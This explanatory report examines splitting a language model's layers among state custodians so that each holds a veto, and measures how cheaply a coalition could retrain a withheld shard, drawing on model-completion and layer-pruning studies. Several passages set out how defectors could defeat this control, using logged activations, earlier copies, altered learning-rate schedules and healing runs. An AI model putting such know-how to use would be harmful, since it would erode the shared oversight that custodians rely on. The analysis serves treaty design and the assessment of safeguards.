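# Splitting a neural network's layers among custodians and recovering the missing weights

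## What each custodian holds and what the scheme must prevent

Several states can jointly control one AI model by splitting it among custodians, which may be the states themselves or other bodies. A model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the whole file and enough computers can run it. Under a split, each custodian keeps a different part of the file, called its shard, on its own machines, and nobody keeps all of it. The custodians must run the model together to get an answer from it, each doing the part of the calculation that uses its numbers.

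A coalition is one or more custodians who want to run the model without the others' consent. It lacks the others' layers but can try to train a substitute for them. If the substitute costs nearly as much as the original model did, a custodian can veto the model's use by refusing to take part, but at one per cent of that cost, refusing only delays the coalition.

Governments are now setting up joint projects that will have to settle who keeps the finished model. On 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected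 start in the second quarter of 2027. The case for pooling is mostly financial. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, and projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028. Partners who share that cost will not want one of them to take the model for itself.

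No published project or treaty draft has turned up that recommends layer shards. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would confine all advanced AI development to one highly secure institution. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, comes closest to a split. It sketches a treaty among nine founding members, under which the project would encrypt the model and give each founding member a part, "if technically feasible". Two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing or something similar. That method produces encoded pieces that reveal nothing and cannot compute anything until enough of them are combined, whereas a layer shard is a working part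 of the model. The idea of using layer shards comes from the machine-learning literature, where *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as an alternative that needs less computation than cryptographic methods.

### Weights, layers and the running sum

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. Its weights are numbers set by training. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of which number multiplies what, they determine what the model does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the number of weights in modern systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. No engineer writes them by hand, and nobody can work out missing weights by inspecting the ones around them. A coalition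 that lacks some weights therefore has to train new ones or steal the old ones.

The weights come in layers, processing blocks that run one after another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture in which the layers mostly share one shape. For each token the model carries a list of numbers, and engineers call the length of that list the model's width. The list begins as a row from a lookup table with one row per token in the vocabulary. Each layer takes the list, calculates a correction and adds it on. If x₀ is the looked-up row and fₖ is the calculation that layer k performs, then

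xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + fₖ(xₖ₋₁),

and after the last layer, number L, the list equals x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_L₋₁). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (The formula simplifies a little. Inside each layer a component called attention also draws on the lists for earlier tokens, which is how context comes in.) At the end the model scores the final list against every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next one.

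Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Unlike the weights, they are recomputed for each query.

The running sum makes a transformer easy to split between custodians. At the boundary between two layers, a single list per token carries everything the earlier layers have contributed, so one custodian's layers can end there and another's can begin. But the running sum also weakens the scheme, because it helps the network tolerate a missing layer. Without layer 50, layer 51 still receives a list of the right length, with the contributions of layers 1 to 49 intact. Only layer 50's term is missing from the sum, so the later layers receive somewhat wrong input and make somewhat wrong corrections. If each layer replaced the previous layer's output instead of adding to it, layer 51 would receive something quite unlike what it received in training.

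### Three ways to divide a model

The number of weights in a standard transformer layer is roughly 12 times the square of the model's width. A model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 would therefore have about 1.2 billion weights per layer and 120 billion across all its layers.

In a layer split, each shard is a run of whole layers. Five custodians would each get 20 layers, or 24 billion weights, which take up 48 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Engineers routinely divide models this way when one machine is too small to hold them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern the use of AI, describes decentralised networks, including Petals, that do this over long distances by spreading a single request over computers in different places.

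In a cross-layer split, each custodian holds a slice of every layer, say a fifth of its weights. All five must compute their portions of a layer's correction and combine the results before moving to the next layer. The usual method needs two such exchanges per layer, or 200 per token in a 100-layer network, while the layer split needs five messages per token. If a message between capitals takes 20 milliseconds, transit adds four seconds per token in the cross-layer split and a tenth of a second in the layer split. Links inside one data centre are fast enough that this matters little, but between states the delay probably rules out the cross-layer split for everyday use.

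Mixture-of-experts models allow a variant of the cross-layer split. Their layers contain many alternative sub-blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Each custodian could hold a fifth of the experts in every layer, with the attention weights and the router either copied to all custodians or left with one. If the router picks eight experts per layer and spreads its choices evenly, the chance that a token uses none of a given custodian's experts is 0.8⁸, about 17%, in one layer and practically nil across 100 layers. Every token would therefore need experts from every custodian. But a coalition that controls the router can restrict it to the experts the coalition holds. The model then answers without any retraining, though perhaps less well, and the loss in quality would have to be measured.

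### One query, five custodians

Suppose custodians A to E hold the imaginary model in runs of 20 layers, and a user submits a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

| Custodian | Receives | Computes | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The text of the prompt | Table lookup, layers 1–20 | Activations, to B |
| B | Activations from A | Layers 21–40 | Activations, to C |
| C | Activations from B | Layers 41–60 | Activations, to D |
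| D | Activations from C | Layers 61–80 | Activations, to E |
| E | Activations from D | Layers 81–100, then the probabilities and the choice of a token | One new token, to A |

Each bundle of activations on this first trip has 1,000 lists of 10,000 numbers, about 20 megabytes, and the trip yields one token. A looks that token up in the table and sends the resulting list round. This time each message is a single list of 20 kilobytes, because each custodian has stored what its own layers need from the earlier tokens. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 trips, or 50 seconds in transit at 20 milliseconds a message, which is slow but usable. Joint training would add a return journey to carry corrections to the weights (gradients) from E back to A.

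Any custodian can halt the answer at any token. A reads the prompt and E chooses the words of the answer, but B, C and D receive only lists of numbers. Unless the rules require A to show them the text, they approve queries without being told what is in them. A treaty meant to let custodians refuse particular uses would therefore need a disclosure rule as well as the split.

### Consent, theft and withdrawal

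The parties split the model so that every use of it requires every custodian's consent. Martic and colleagues count training as a use, so each party has to consent to every forward pass, which runs the model, and every backward pass, which changes it.

Preventing outsiders from stealing the model is a separate aim, and the split offers only limited protection. A thief has to break into five sites instead of one, but each stolen shard is in usable form and the thief can keep it, so they can collect the set over years, starting with the most careless custodian. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. A thief with four of the five shards can also try to train a replacement for the fifth, much as a coalition of four custodians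 could.

Splitting the layers makes the model less available, because it cannot run if any custodian withdraws or goes offline. If each of the five is online 99% of the time and their failures are independent, the model is up 95% of the time, or down about 18 days a year. A custodian who leaves for good takes 20 layers along. Spare copies would help, but whoever holds a spare can run those layers without the custodian, who then loses its veto. Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, any six of the nine founding members can decrypt the model, so it survives three departures, but no single member can block it. In the same note, distributing the encrypted parts is meant to guard against a member's defection, in particular the United States taking over the data centres, while strong information security is meant to prevent theft by non-members.

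### Why a missing shard is not yet a veto

A shard can be necessary to run the model and still be easy to replace. Suppose a custodian held only the scaling factors that a transformer applies just before its final scoring step, 10,000 numbers out of 120 billion. The other custodians could not run the model without them, but they could train new ones with very little compute and end the custodian's veto within a week.

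A custodian's veto lasts only if its shard is expensive to replace. A coalition has reason to train a substitute whenever the cost of doing so, R, is less than what it gains by running the model without consent. R depends on the size of the coalition and on how good the substitute has to be, since a coalition may settle for a slightly worse model. Two custodians acting against the other three have to replace 60 layers, while four acting against one have to replace only 20. Each custodian's veto is therefore weakest when all the others oppose it, which is the situation the veto is meant to handle.

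R also has a ceiling, because a coalition can always ignore its shards and train a new model. No split protects against states that are able and willing to pay for that. An assessor needs to know how far below the ceiling R lies. Completion hardness measures this as the cost of replacing the missing part divided by the cost of reaching the same performance in the original training. It can change after the treaty is signed, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve while the shard stays the same. A low R may still give the other custodians a few weeks to notice and respond, which is useful, but a treaty should not describe that delay as a veto.

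### What a coalition can bring to the attempt

Martic and colleagues assume an adversary who has everything except the missing weights. This seems about right for states in a joint project, since members would acquire most of what they need through their ordinary work together.

The custodians have their own shards, and they know the architecture because they have been running it. In a layer split, they also know the exact format of the missing layers' input and output, each of which is a list of 10,000 numbers per token.

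Computing power varies more from state to state. Forethought would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member can reach. In a milder variant in Forethought's footnotes, each member would own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy them. Either measure would make a replacement harder to train by removing machines to train it on. Neither covers chips outside the project, and a member with a large national industry has many of them.

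Training data is unlikely to be scarce. Abecassis and colleagues point out that most of what frontier developers train on is already public. The costly remainder is expert labelling, which they suggest partners should pay for together. Unless the project restricts access, each partner may well end up with a copy of the data.

A coalition can have recorded queries only if the custodians have run the model together. Suppose C is the custodian who refuses. B has sent C every list that went into layers 41–60, and D has received every list that came out. If both kept records, together they have examples of the exact calculation they are missing. One query with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer supplies about 1,500 input–output pairs. A million such queries supply 1.5 billion pairs, or about 60 terabytes, which is a modest amount for a state to store. Martic and colleagues mention that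 an attacker might have past activations and might be able to insert its own examples into the training data. A coalition without C's neighbours has less information, though its members may still have kept prompts and the whole model's answers.

Finally, earlier versions of the model may still exist. If one data centre trained the whole model and then handed out the shards, everyone's veto depends on that centre having deleted its copy. Reassigning shards creates a similar problem, since a custodian who held layers 1–20 last year and holds layers 21–40 now may have kept both. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a design for training a model among participants who do not trust one another, builds its defence around the danger that participants can hide their identity and gather different parts at different times. A project that starts from a publicly released model to save money gives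 every coalition an earlier version of all 100 layers before any shards are handed out.

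## Measuring how hard a missing layer is to replace

A coalition that has the training data, the computers and every shard but one still has to train the missing part. In 2018 Martic and colleagues at DeepMind set out to measure how much training it takes to restore a network's original performance, given some of its trained weights and either the full training data or a simulator of the environment it learned in. They called this the model completion problem. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Bob could train a new first layer, so the amount of training this takes is an upper limit on the protection Alice gets from the split.

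### The formula

Training lowers a network's loss, which is a score for how badly it performs. For the image classifiers in the paper, the loss is the share of test images the network labels wrongly. Call the untrained network's loss ℓ₀ and the best loss the original training reached ℓ*. Since a coalition may settle for something a little worse than ℓ*, the target is adjustable:

ℓ(α) = α·ℓ* + (1 − α)·ℓ₀

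Here α is the share of the original improvement that the coalition wants back. At α = 1 it wants all of it. Completion hardness is then

H(α) = inf over T′ of E[ C′(ℓ(α)) / C(ℓ(α)) ]

The denominator, C, is the number of steps the original training took to bring the loss down to ℓ(α). The numerator, C′, is the number of steps retraining takes to reach the same loss, starting from the surviving weights with fresh random numbers in place of the missing ones. T′ is a retraining procedure, and "inf" (infimum) means that the formula uses the available procedure that needs the fewest steps. E is an average over random choices, such as the numbers a run starts from. A step is one batch of images or one move in a game, and the formula counts all steps equally.

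Suppose an untrained classifier gets every image wrong and a fully trained one gets 25% wrong. With made-up step counts, the calculation looks like this:

| α | Target error | Original training | Retraining | Hardness | Retraining as a share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 50,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 0.40 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 2,000 steps | 400 steps | 0.20 | 0.8% |

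The last two columns agree only in the top row. A hardness of 0.10 at α = 0.8 means that the coalition needs a tenth of the training the original run needed to reach the same target. Because the original run reached that target early, this is less than a tenth of its full training. Hardness can also rise as the target gets easier, as it does between the second and third rows, even though the coalition needs less training in total.

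To convert a hardness at a lower threshold into training time, an assessor needs to know how quickly the original training reached that threshold, which varies widely between tasks. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, timed training methods on nine tasks and also tried targets 10% easier than the standard ones. Their baseline method reached the easier target in about 5% of the usual time for predicting clicks on advertisements and about 75% for language modelling. (They relaxed the target score directly, so this is not the same as α = 0.9.) With those figures, a hardness of 0.10 would come to 0.5% of the full training time for click prediction and 7.5% for language modelling.

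The paper's low α thresholds, which describe a mediocre but working image classifier, would describe a nearly useless language model. A language model's loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens, an untrained model that gives every token equal probability has a loss of about 11. If training reduces that to 2, then α = 0.8 allows a loss of 3.8. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. At 3.8, that number rises to 45, and no state would break a treaty to get a model that poor. A loss of 2.1, which a coalition might well accept, corresponds to α = 0.99.

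### Why every measured value is an upper bound

The formula asks for the cheapest of all feasible retraining procedures, and nobody can try them all. Martic and colleagues tried four:

- training all the weights together, old and new
- freezing the surviving weights and training only the new ones
- giving the missing layer more weights than it originally had, in the hope that a larger set of random starting points contains a good one
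- drawing the starting numbers from a different distribution

A better procedure might need less compute than the best of these, and they thought it likely that "much faster retraining procedures exist". A low measurement is therefore more informative than a high one. If someone replaces a layer using 5% of the original training compute, the layer is easy to replace, and further research won't make it harder. A best result of 70% shows only that none of the four procedures tried did better.

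Training methods have improved since 2018, and a coalition could pick one suited to a short job. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that a newer method, Muon, ranked sixth at the standard targets but first when they made the targets 12% easier. So a method that is mediocre for training a whole model may be the best one for quickly reaching most of its performance.

The hardness ratio can't exceed 1, because a coalition can always repeat the original training. Its denominator stays fixed at the cost of that training, while the cost of training from scratch falls. If better methods halve the cost of training from scratch, hardness drops to 0.5 or below even for a coalition that holds no weights. A value under 1 therefore doesn't show that the surviving weights helped, so an assessor should also compare the cost of completion with the current cost of starting over.

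### One layer at a time, in five networks

In each experiment, Martic and colleagues trained a network, replaced the weights in one layer or block with random numbers, and counted the training steps until the network was as good as before. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet (eight layers, no skip connections) and ResNet50 (fifty layers, with skip connections). A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output, as in the running sum of a transformer. They trained both classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

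The other three networks learned by trial and error with a reward for success, a method called reinforcement learning. A3C and Rainbow played Atari video games, with a separate network for each game. A single IMPALA network learned 28 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world.

The table gives median hardness for full recovery (α = 1). Ranges cover the different layers or blocks tested.

| Network and missing part | All weights retrained | Surviving weights frozen |
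|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, any part tested | 0.34–0.36 | 1.00 |
| AlexNet, any part tested | 0.39–0.44 | 1.00 |
| A3C, first layer | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| A3C, other layers | 0.11–0.65 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Rainbow, stored experience kept | 0.39–0.52 | 0.59–0.90 |
| Rainbow, stored experience deleted | 0.70–0.71 | 0.88–1.00 |
| IMPALA, any part tested | 0.39–0.51 | 0.41–0.67 |

Hardness is the least work any procedure needs to replace a layer, so the lower figure for a given layer in each row is its measured hardness. For A3C's first layer, the most obvious procedure alone would have given 0.92. Trying one alternative lowered the estimate by more than a quarter, to 0.66.

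The medians don't show how much the runs varied. Each image experiment had only three runs, and when AlexNet's first layer was missing, two of them needed about 0.39 of the original training while the third came out at 1.00. The median is 0.39, but the mean, which the formula requires, is 0.59. IMPALA's five runs varied almost as widely, from 0.26 to 0.84 for one of its layers. A coalition planning a single very expensive retraining run would have to allow for this variation, though it could also watch the loss and abandon a bad run early.

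In the image classifiers, freezing the surviving weights gave exactly 1.00 in every run at full recovery, probably because the frozen networks never got back to the original loss and 1.00 is the cap. An older experiment suggests why. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) froze the lower layers of a trained eight-layer classifier, reset the upper ones to random values and retrained those on the same images. Freezing the first four or five layers left the network worse than the original, but it recovered when all the layers could learn. They concluded that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training in ways that the new layers can't rediscover alone. A coalition can largely avoid this problem because it is free to change the weights it holds.

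### What makes a layer hard to replace

A layer's size matters little to how hard it is to replace. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights and its second fully connected layer has 16.8 million, roughly 480 times as many, yet their medians for full recovery are 0.39 and 0.41. In A3C, one layer holds 93% of the network's weights and has a hardness of 0.33, while the first layer holds less than 1% and has a hardness of 0.66. A treaty that gave each state an equal number of weights would therefore not necessarily give each an equally strong veto.

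In A3C, the missing layer's position mattered a great deal, and full recovery gets steadily easier from the first layer to the last. The first layer turns the game's pixels into features the later layers can use. When its weights are random, the later layers receive meaningless input, and if they are free to learn, they probably adapt to it and lose what they had learned. That would explain why freezing them helped with A3C's first two layers but not with layers further up. In Rainbow, though, freezing made recovery worse for every layer tested, so this explanation can't be general.

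Skip connections made completion easier. The difference is small at full recovery, 0.35 against 0.4, and much clearer at the lower thresholds. These are the median values with all weights retrained (the paper labels ResNet50's blocks differently from one threshold to the next, so only the ranges are safe to compare):

| α | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.39–0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.04–0.39 | 0.50 |
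| 0.8 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.06–0.18 |

With the surviving weights frozen, the two networks differ even more at α = 0.8. ResNet50 needed 0.08 or less, while the figure for AlexNet was 1.00 for every layer. Depth may explain some of this difference, since one block is a smaller part of a fifty-layer network than one layer is of an eight-layer network.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, offer an explanation. A signal in a network with skip connections can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. A network without skip connections has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it. They tested this by deleting layers from trained networks without retraining. Deleting any one layer from VGG, a classifier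 without skip connections, reduced it to guessing, while deleting one of the 54 blocks of a residual network usually made no noticeable difference.

The exceptions were the blocks where the network shrinks the image. Their input and output have different sizes, so the skip connection has to transform its input instead of copying it. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) left these blocks out when averaging the damage from resetting single blocks to the values they had before training. Resetting one of the remaining blocks in a ResNet50, without retraining, raised the ImageNet error from 34.7% to 38.5% on average. In a 152-layer version, the error rose from 31.7% to 32.4%.

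Martic and colleagues reset the first residual block in each section of ResNet50. Zhang and colleagues identify these as the blocks whose skip connection is not a plain copy, so the ResNet50 figures may overstate how hard an ordinary block is to replace. Consistent with this, the median at α = 0.9 fell from 0.39 to 0.18 when Martic and colleagues reset such a block but kept its learned skip connection. Transformer layers normally have plain-copy skip connections throughout, so ResNet50 is a better guide to them than AlexNet, and ordinary ResNet blocks would be better still.

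Stored experience made the largest difference in Rainbow, which learns from a replay buffer, a memory of past moves and their results. With all weights retrained, replacing the first layer took 0.71 of the original training when the researchers emptied the buffer and 0.52 when they kept it. For the second layer, the figures were 0.70 and 0.39. A network with an empty buffer has to play many games badly before it collects examples of good play, whereas one with the old buffer has them from the start. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same effect in experiments that reset some of an agent's layers during training for a different purpose. The agents recovered quickly because they kept their buffers, and emptying the buffers did serious harm. In a joint project, any records the custodians have kept of the model's past behaviour would be the counterpart of the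 buffer.

Martic and colleagues also concluded that networks trained by reinforcement learning are harder to complete than image classifiers. That holds for A3C's lower layers, for Rainbow without its buffer, and for most comparisons at the lower thresholds. But at full recovery, A3C's last three parts have hardness values between 0.11 and 0.33, lower than any part of either classifier.

### Where the 40 per cent came from

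The paper's most memorable figure is probably that replacing a layer takes about 40% of the original training. This figure deserves some suspicion because, in the two image classifiers, it varies by only a few percentage points between layers that do different jobs and differ in size by a factor of several hundred. The layers share a learning-rate schedule, which may explain the similarity.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Each step is partly noise because it relies on a small random batch of data, so a high rate keeps the weights moving around the best solution without settling. Engineers therefore start with a high rate and lower it later, and the loss often drops sharply when they do. In a toy simulation in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the average loss was 0.2142 with a constant rate and 0.0025 with a rate lowered in stages.

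AlexNet's original training ran for 120,000 batches, with learning rate cuts after 60,000, 90,000 and 105,000. For retraining, Martic and colleagues moved the first two cuts to 30,000 and 45,000. At α = 0.9, every layer had a hardness of 0.5 in every run, which is 30,000 divided by 60,000. Both the original and the retrained networks apparently crossed the α = 0.9 threshold as soon as the learning rate was first cut.

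The full-recovery figures fit the same explanation. If retraining reached the original loss just after its second cut, and the original training reached its best result after its last cut, the ratio would be between 45,000/120,000 and 45,000/105,000, or 0.38 and 0.43. The medians range from 0.39 to 0.44. ResNet50's retraining had one cut, at 20,000 batches, and its original training ran for 60,000. If the original training reached its best result near the end, the ratio would be a little over 0.33. The medians range from 0.34 to 0.36.

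This is an inference from the published timetables, which the paper doesn't state. Lowering the learning rate at the end also doesn't always reduce the loss. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) shows that the effect depends on the type of noise and the training method. But two other patterns support the inference. At α = 0.8, which AlexNet could reach before any cut, its layers do differ, from 0.08 to 0.22. And A3C, whose learning rate fell smoothly, shows large differences between layers at every threshold.

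If the inference is right, the 40% mostly reflects when the researchers chose to lower the learning rate. A coalition that lowered it earlier might recover the model with much less training, or might fall slightly short of full performance. Only an experiment with several schedules could settle which. The published results also lack a useful control, an AlexNet trained from scratch on the shortened schedule. If that network came close to the original's performance, much of the apparent reduction in training would be due to the schedule and little to the surviving weights.

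The denominator is also uncertain, because the amount of original training depends on when somebody decided to stop. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, list deciding when training is complete as one of the basic difficulties in comparing training methods. ResNet50's 60,000 batches of 64 images come to 3.8 million images, or three passes through ImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for a hundred passes. The 64 may have been the batch size on each of several machines. If it wasn't, this ResNet50 was far from fully trained, and 0.35 is the fraction of the original training needed to get back to a rather poor result.

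### From one layer to a shard

Each custodian in a five-way layer split of a 100-layer model would hold 20 layers, but Martic and colleagues never removed more than one layer or block at a time. Their figures can't be multiplied by 20, because hardness can't exceed 1 and the replacement layers would learn together. The figures can't be used unchanged either, because Veit and colleagues found that error rises smoothly as more blocks are deleted, although their network still got about 80% of images right with 10 of its 54 blocks gone. Zhang and colleagues found networks less tolerant. Blocks that they could reset one at a time without much harm generally could not all be reset together, although about half could if chosen well, for instance every other one. A layer split removes consecutive layers, which networks tolerate less well than the loss of every other block.

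These deletion tests involved no retraining, so they show how much a network loses without a layer but not how much retraining it would need to recover. A network can fail completely without a layer and still relearn it quickly. AlexNet's fifth layer is an example, at least at the lower thresholds. The network never reached α = 0.8 with the neighbouring layers frozen, but it reached that threshold in 0.08 of the original time when all layers could learn.

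Martic and colleagues did not test a cross-layer split, where each custodian holds a slice of every layer. They expected the missing slice to be easier to replace than a missing layer, because dropout, a common training technique, switches off random parts of every layer so that the network learns to work without them. This argument is plausible for small random gaps, but weaker if the network trained without dropout or if the missing slice is a fifth of every layer.

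None of the five networks is a language model, and all are tiny by current standards. AlexNet has 26 million weights and A3C has 1.3 million. Researchers have since removed blocks of consecutive layers from large language models and retrained what was left, which is closer to the situation a coalition of custodians would face.

Martic and colleagues argue only that splitting may be feasible where training is very expensive, because a defector may be unable to afford even 40% of the training cost to replace the missing layers. This is reasonable, but it depends on the defector's budget. At the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading training run in 2028, 40% is about $2.6 billion, which would stop most companies and many governments acting alone. Four states acting together against a fifth would pay $660 million each. If a better training schedule cut the figure to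 5%, they would pay about $80 million each, and a rich state might spend that to avoid needing the fifth state's consent.

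## What language models lose without some layers, and what further training restores

Companies sometimes delete whole layers from a language model so that it can run on cheaper hardware, which is called layer pruning. Pruning usually damages the model, so engineers often follow it with healing, a short round of further training in which the remaining layers adjust to the loss. A coalition of custodians is missing layers in a similar way when one custodian refuses to take part, and pruning studies are the closest thing to a test of what the coalition could do about it.

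### Why some layers matter less than others

Each transformer layer adds a correction to a running sum. Call the sum X_pre as it reaches the first missing layer, and X_post as it would have left the last one. As Yun, Jo and colleagues note in *Ghosted Layers* (2026),

X_post = X_pre + Δ,

where Δ is the total of the missing corrections. The next surviving layer receives X_pre, so its input is wrong by exactly Δ. The damage depends on how large Δ is and on what the later layers do with the error.

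Neighbouring layers in the middle of a network often do similar work. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium, an old 24-layer model, by replacing one layer with a copy of another and measuring how much the predictions changed. Most of the layers from 3 to 12 (counting from 0) could replace one another with little effect, but no other layer could replace the first or the last. Garcia hypothesizes that the first layers process the tokens and their positions, the last layers prepare the prediction, and the middle layers repeat much the same refinement.

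Garcia also deleted layers outright and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers and 8 billion weights, whose perplexity was 8.31 when intact:

| Layers removed (counting from 0) | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.07 | 9% |
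| 2 | 10.31 | 24% |
| 24–26 | 11.65 | 40% |
| 22–26 | 15.37 | 85% |
| 7–11 | 15.35 | 85% |
| 2–6 | 71.84 | 765% |

Five layers are 16% of this model, a little less than one custodian's share in a five-way split. Removing five layers near the start did far more damage than removing five further along, so custodians who hold the same number of layers can withhold very different amounts of performance. The damage also grew faster than the number of layers removed. In GPT-2 Medium, losing one layer raised perplexity by 5% and losing three raised it by 22%. All these figures come from before any retraining.

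A small correction can still matter a great deal if later layers amplify it. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that removing a layer that barely changes a transformer's running sum can take accuracy from perfect to zero. They found a milder real case in OLMo, another open model, where layer 16 changes the sum very little but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. The effect also varied by task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on one mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming one. Because the size of a layer's correction is a poor guide to the effect of removing it, anyone dividing a model into shards would have to test each removal on the tasks that matter.

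### What light healing restores

An early and influential result came from *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), by Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues. They removed consecutive layers across which the running sum changed little, then healed the model, meaning they trained it further to repair the damage. For this they used QLoRA, which saves memory by freezing the model's own weights in compressed form and training small extra matrices alongside them. In Garcia's summary, some open models could lose up to half their layers with minimal degradation. But the result depended on the test. As Hinostroza and colleagues recount, a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, through the early removals, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell immediately and kept falling.

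Hinostroza and colleagues then tested how much the choice of layers matters. They chose which layers to remove from Llama-3-8B in three ways: by measuring which removals reduced accuracy least, by finding which layers changed the running sum least, and at random. They then trained each pruned version further with LoRA, which is similar to QLoRA but without the compression. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

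| Layers removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by small change | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | Competitive with both |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

When 25% of the layers were removed, further training ("healing") nearly erased the advantage of choosing those layers well, but at 50% a good choice was worth twice as much as a random one. This suggests that being unable to choose which layers are missing would do little harm to a coalition missing one shard of five, but a lot to one missing two or three. However, the random removals were scattered through the network, while a custodian's layers are consecutive, and losing consecutive layers is probably worse.

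A healed model's score of 60 should be compared with the intact model's score rather than with 100. The intact model averages 70% on the eight multiple-choice tests the paper uses elsewhere, or about 55 on this scale. If the healing experiment used the same tests, the healed models beat the original, probably because healing also taught them the tests. The researchers also trained for up to ten rounds and reported the best one, which they chose by the test scores themselves. So a model can lose a quarter of its layers and still learn to pass these tests, but this doesn't establish that its general ability came back.

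Garcia removed one or three carefully chosen layers from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, and gave each version 200 small LoRA training steps, about 26,000 tokens in all. As a control, Garcia gave the intact model the same training.

| Version | Perplexity before training | Perplexity after training | Share of the damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 23.5 | 17.3 | |
| One layer removed | 24.2 | 17.6 | 60% |
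| Three layers removed | 26.8 | 19.0 | 48% |

After further training, the model missing one layer scored 17.6 and the model missing three scored 19.0, both better than the original model's 23.5 (lower is better). Most of that improvement came from training on text from the same source as the test. Compared with the control, an intact model given the same training, the model missing one layer was 0.3 worse, down from 0.7 before training, and the model missing three was 1.7 worse, down from 3.3.

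Undoing half the damage with so little training is impressive, but perplexity can understate how much ability a model has lost. In another of Garcia's tests, removing the most dispensable layer from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 2.5%. The same kind of removal lowered the model's score by a quarter on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the exact last word of a passage. A coalition that measured only perplexity could easily overestimate how much it had recovered.

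### Mathematics comes back slowly

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed about 25% of the layers from four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They then trained each pruned model to imitate the intact model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but at best 63% on tests where it had to write out a mathematics solution, a program or a summary of an article.

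Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A model that guesses still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so it appears to retain much of an ability it has lost. Multi-step writing doesn't fully explain the contrast either, because pruning also reduced accuracy on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose single-digit answers take only one token. Qwen2.5-7B got 96% of these right when intact, 37% after pruning and 74% after healing. The researchers also had another model classify 100 wrong answers to word problems from the intact model and 100 from the healed one. Errors of logic were about equally common (67 and 66), but pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23.

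More training on the target task helped but didn't close the gap. The researchers next trained all the weights of three pruned models on the intact models' answers to GSM8K's own practice problems:

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | Not given | 11.3% |

They then gave the pruned Qwen model about ten times as much general healing data, a million answers from the intact model. Its average score on the writing tests rose only from 47% to 48% of the original model's. Within that average, mathematics rose from 33% to 54%, but summarising and one of the two programming tests got worse. The flat average is therefore weak evidence that extra training is useless. The results show that a fixed mixture of healing data can restore one ability while weakening another,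 and a coalition could adjust its mixture.

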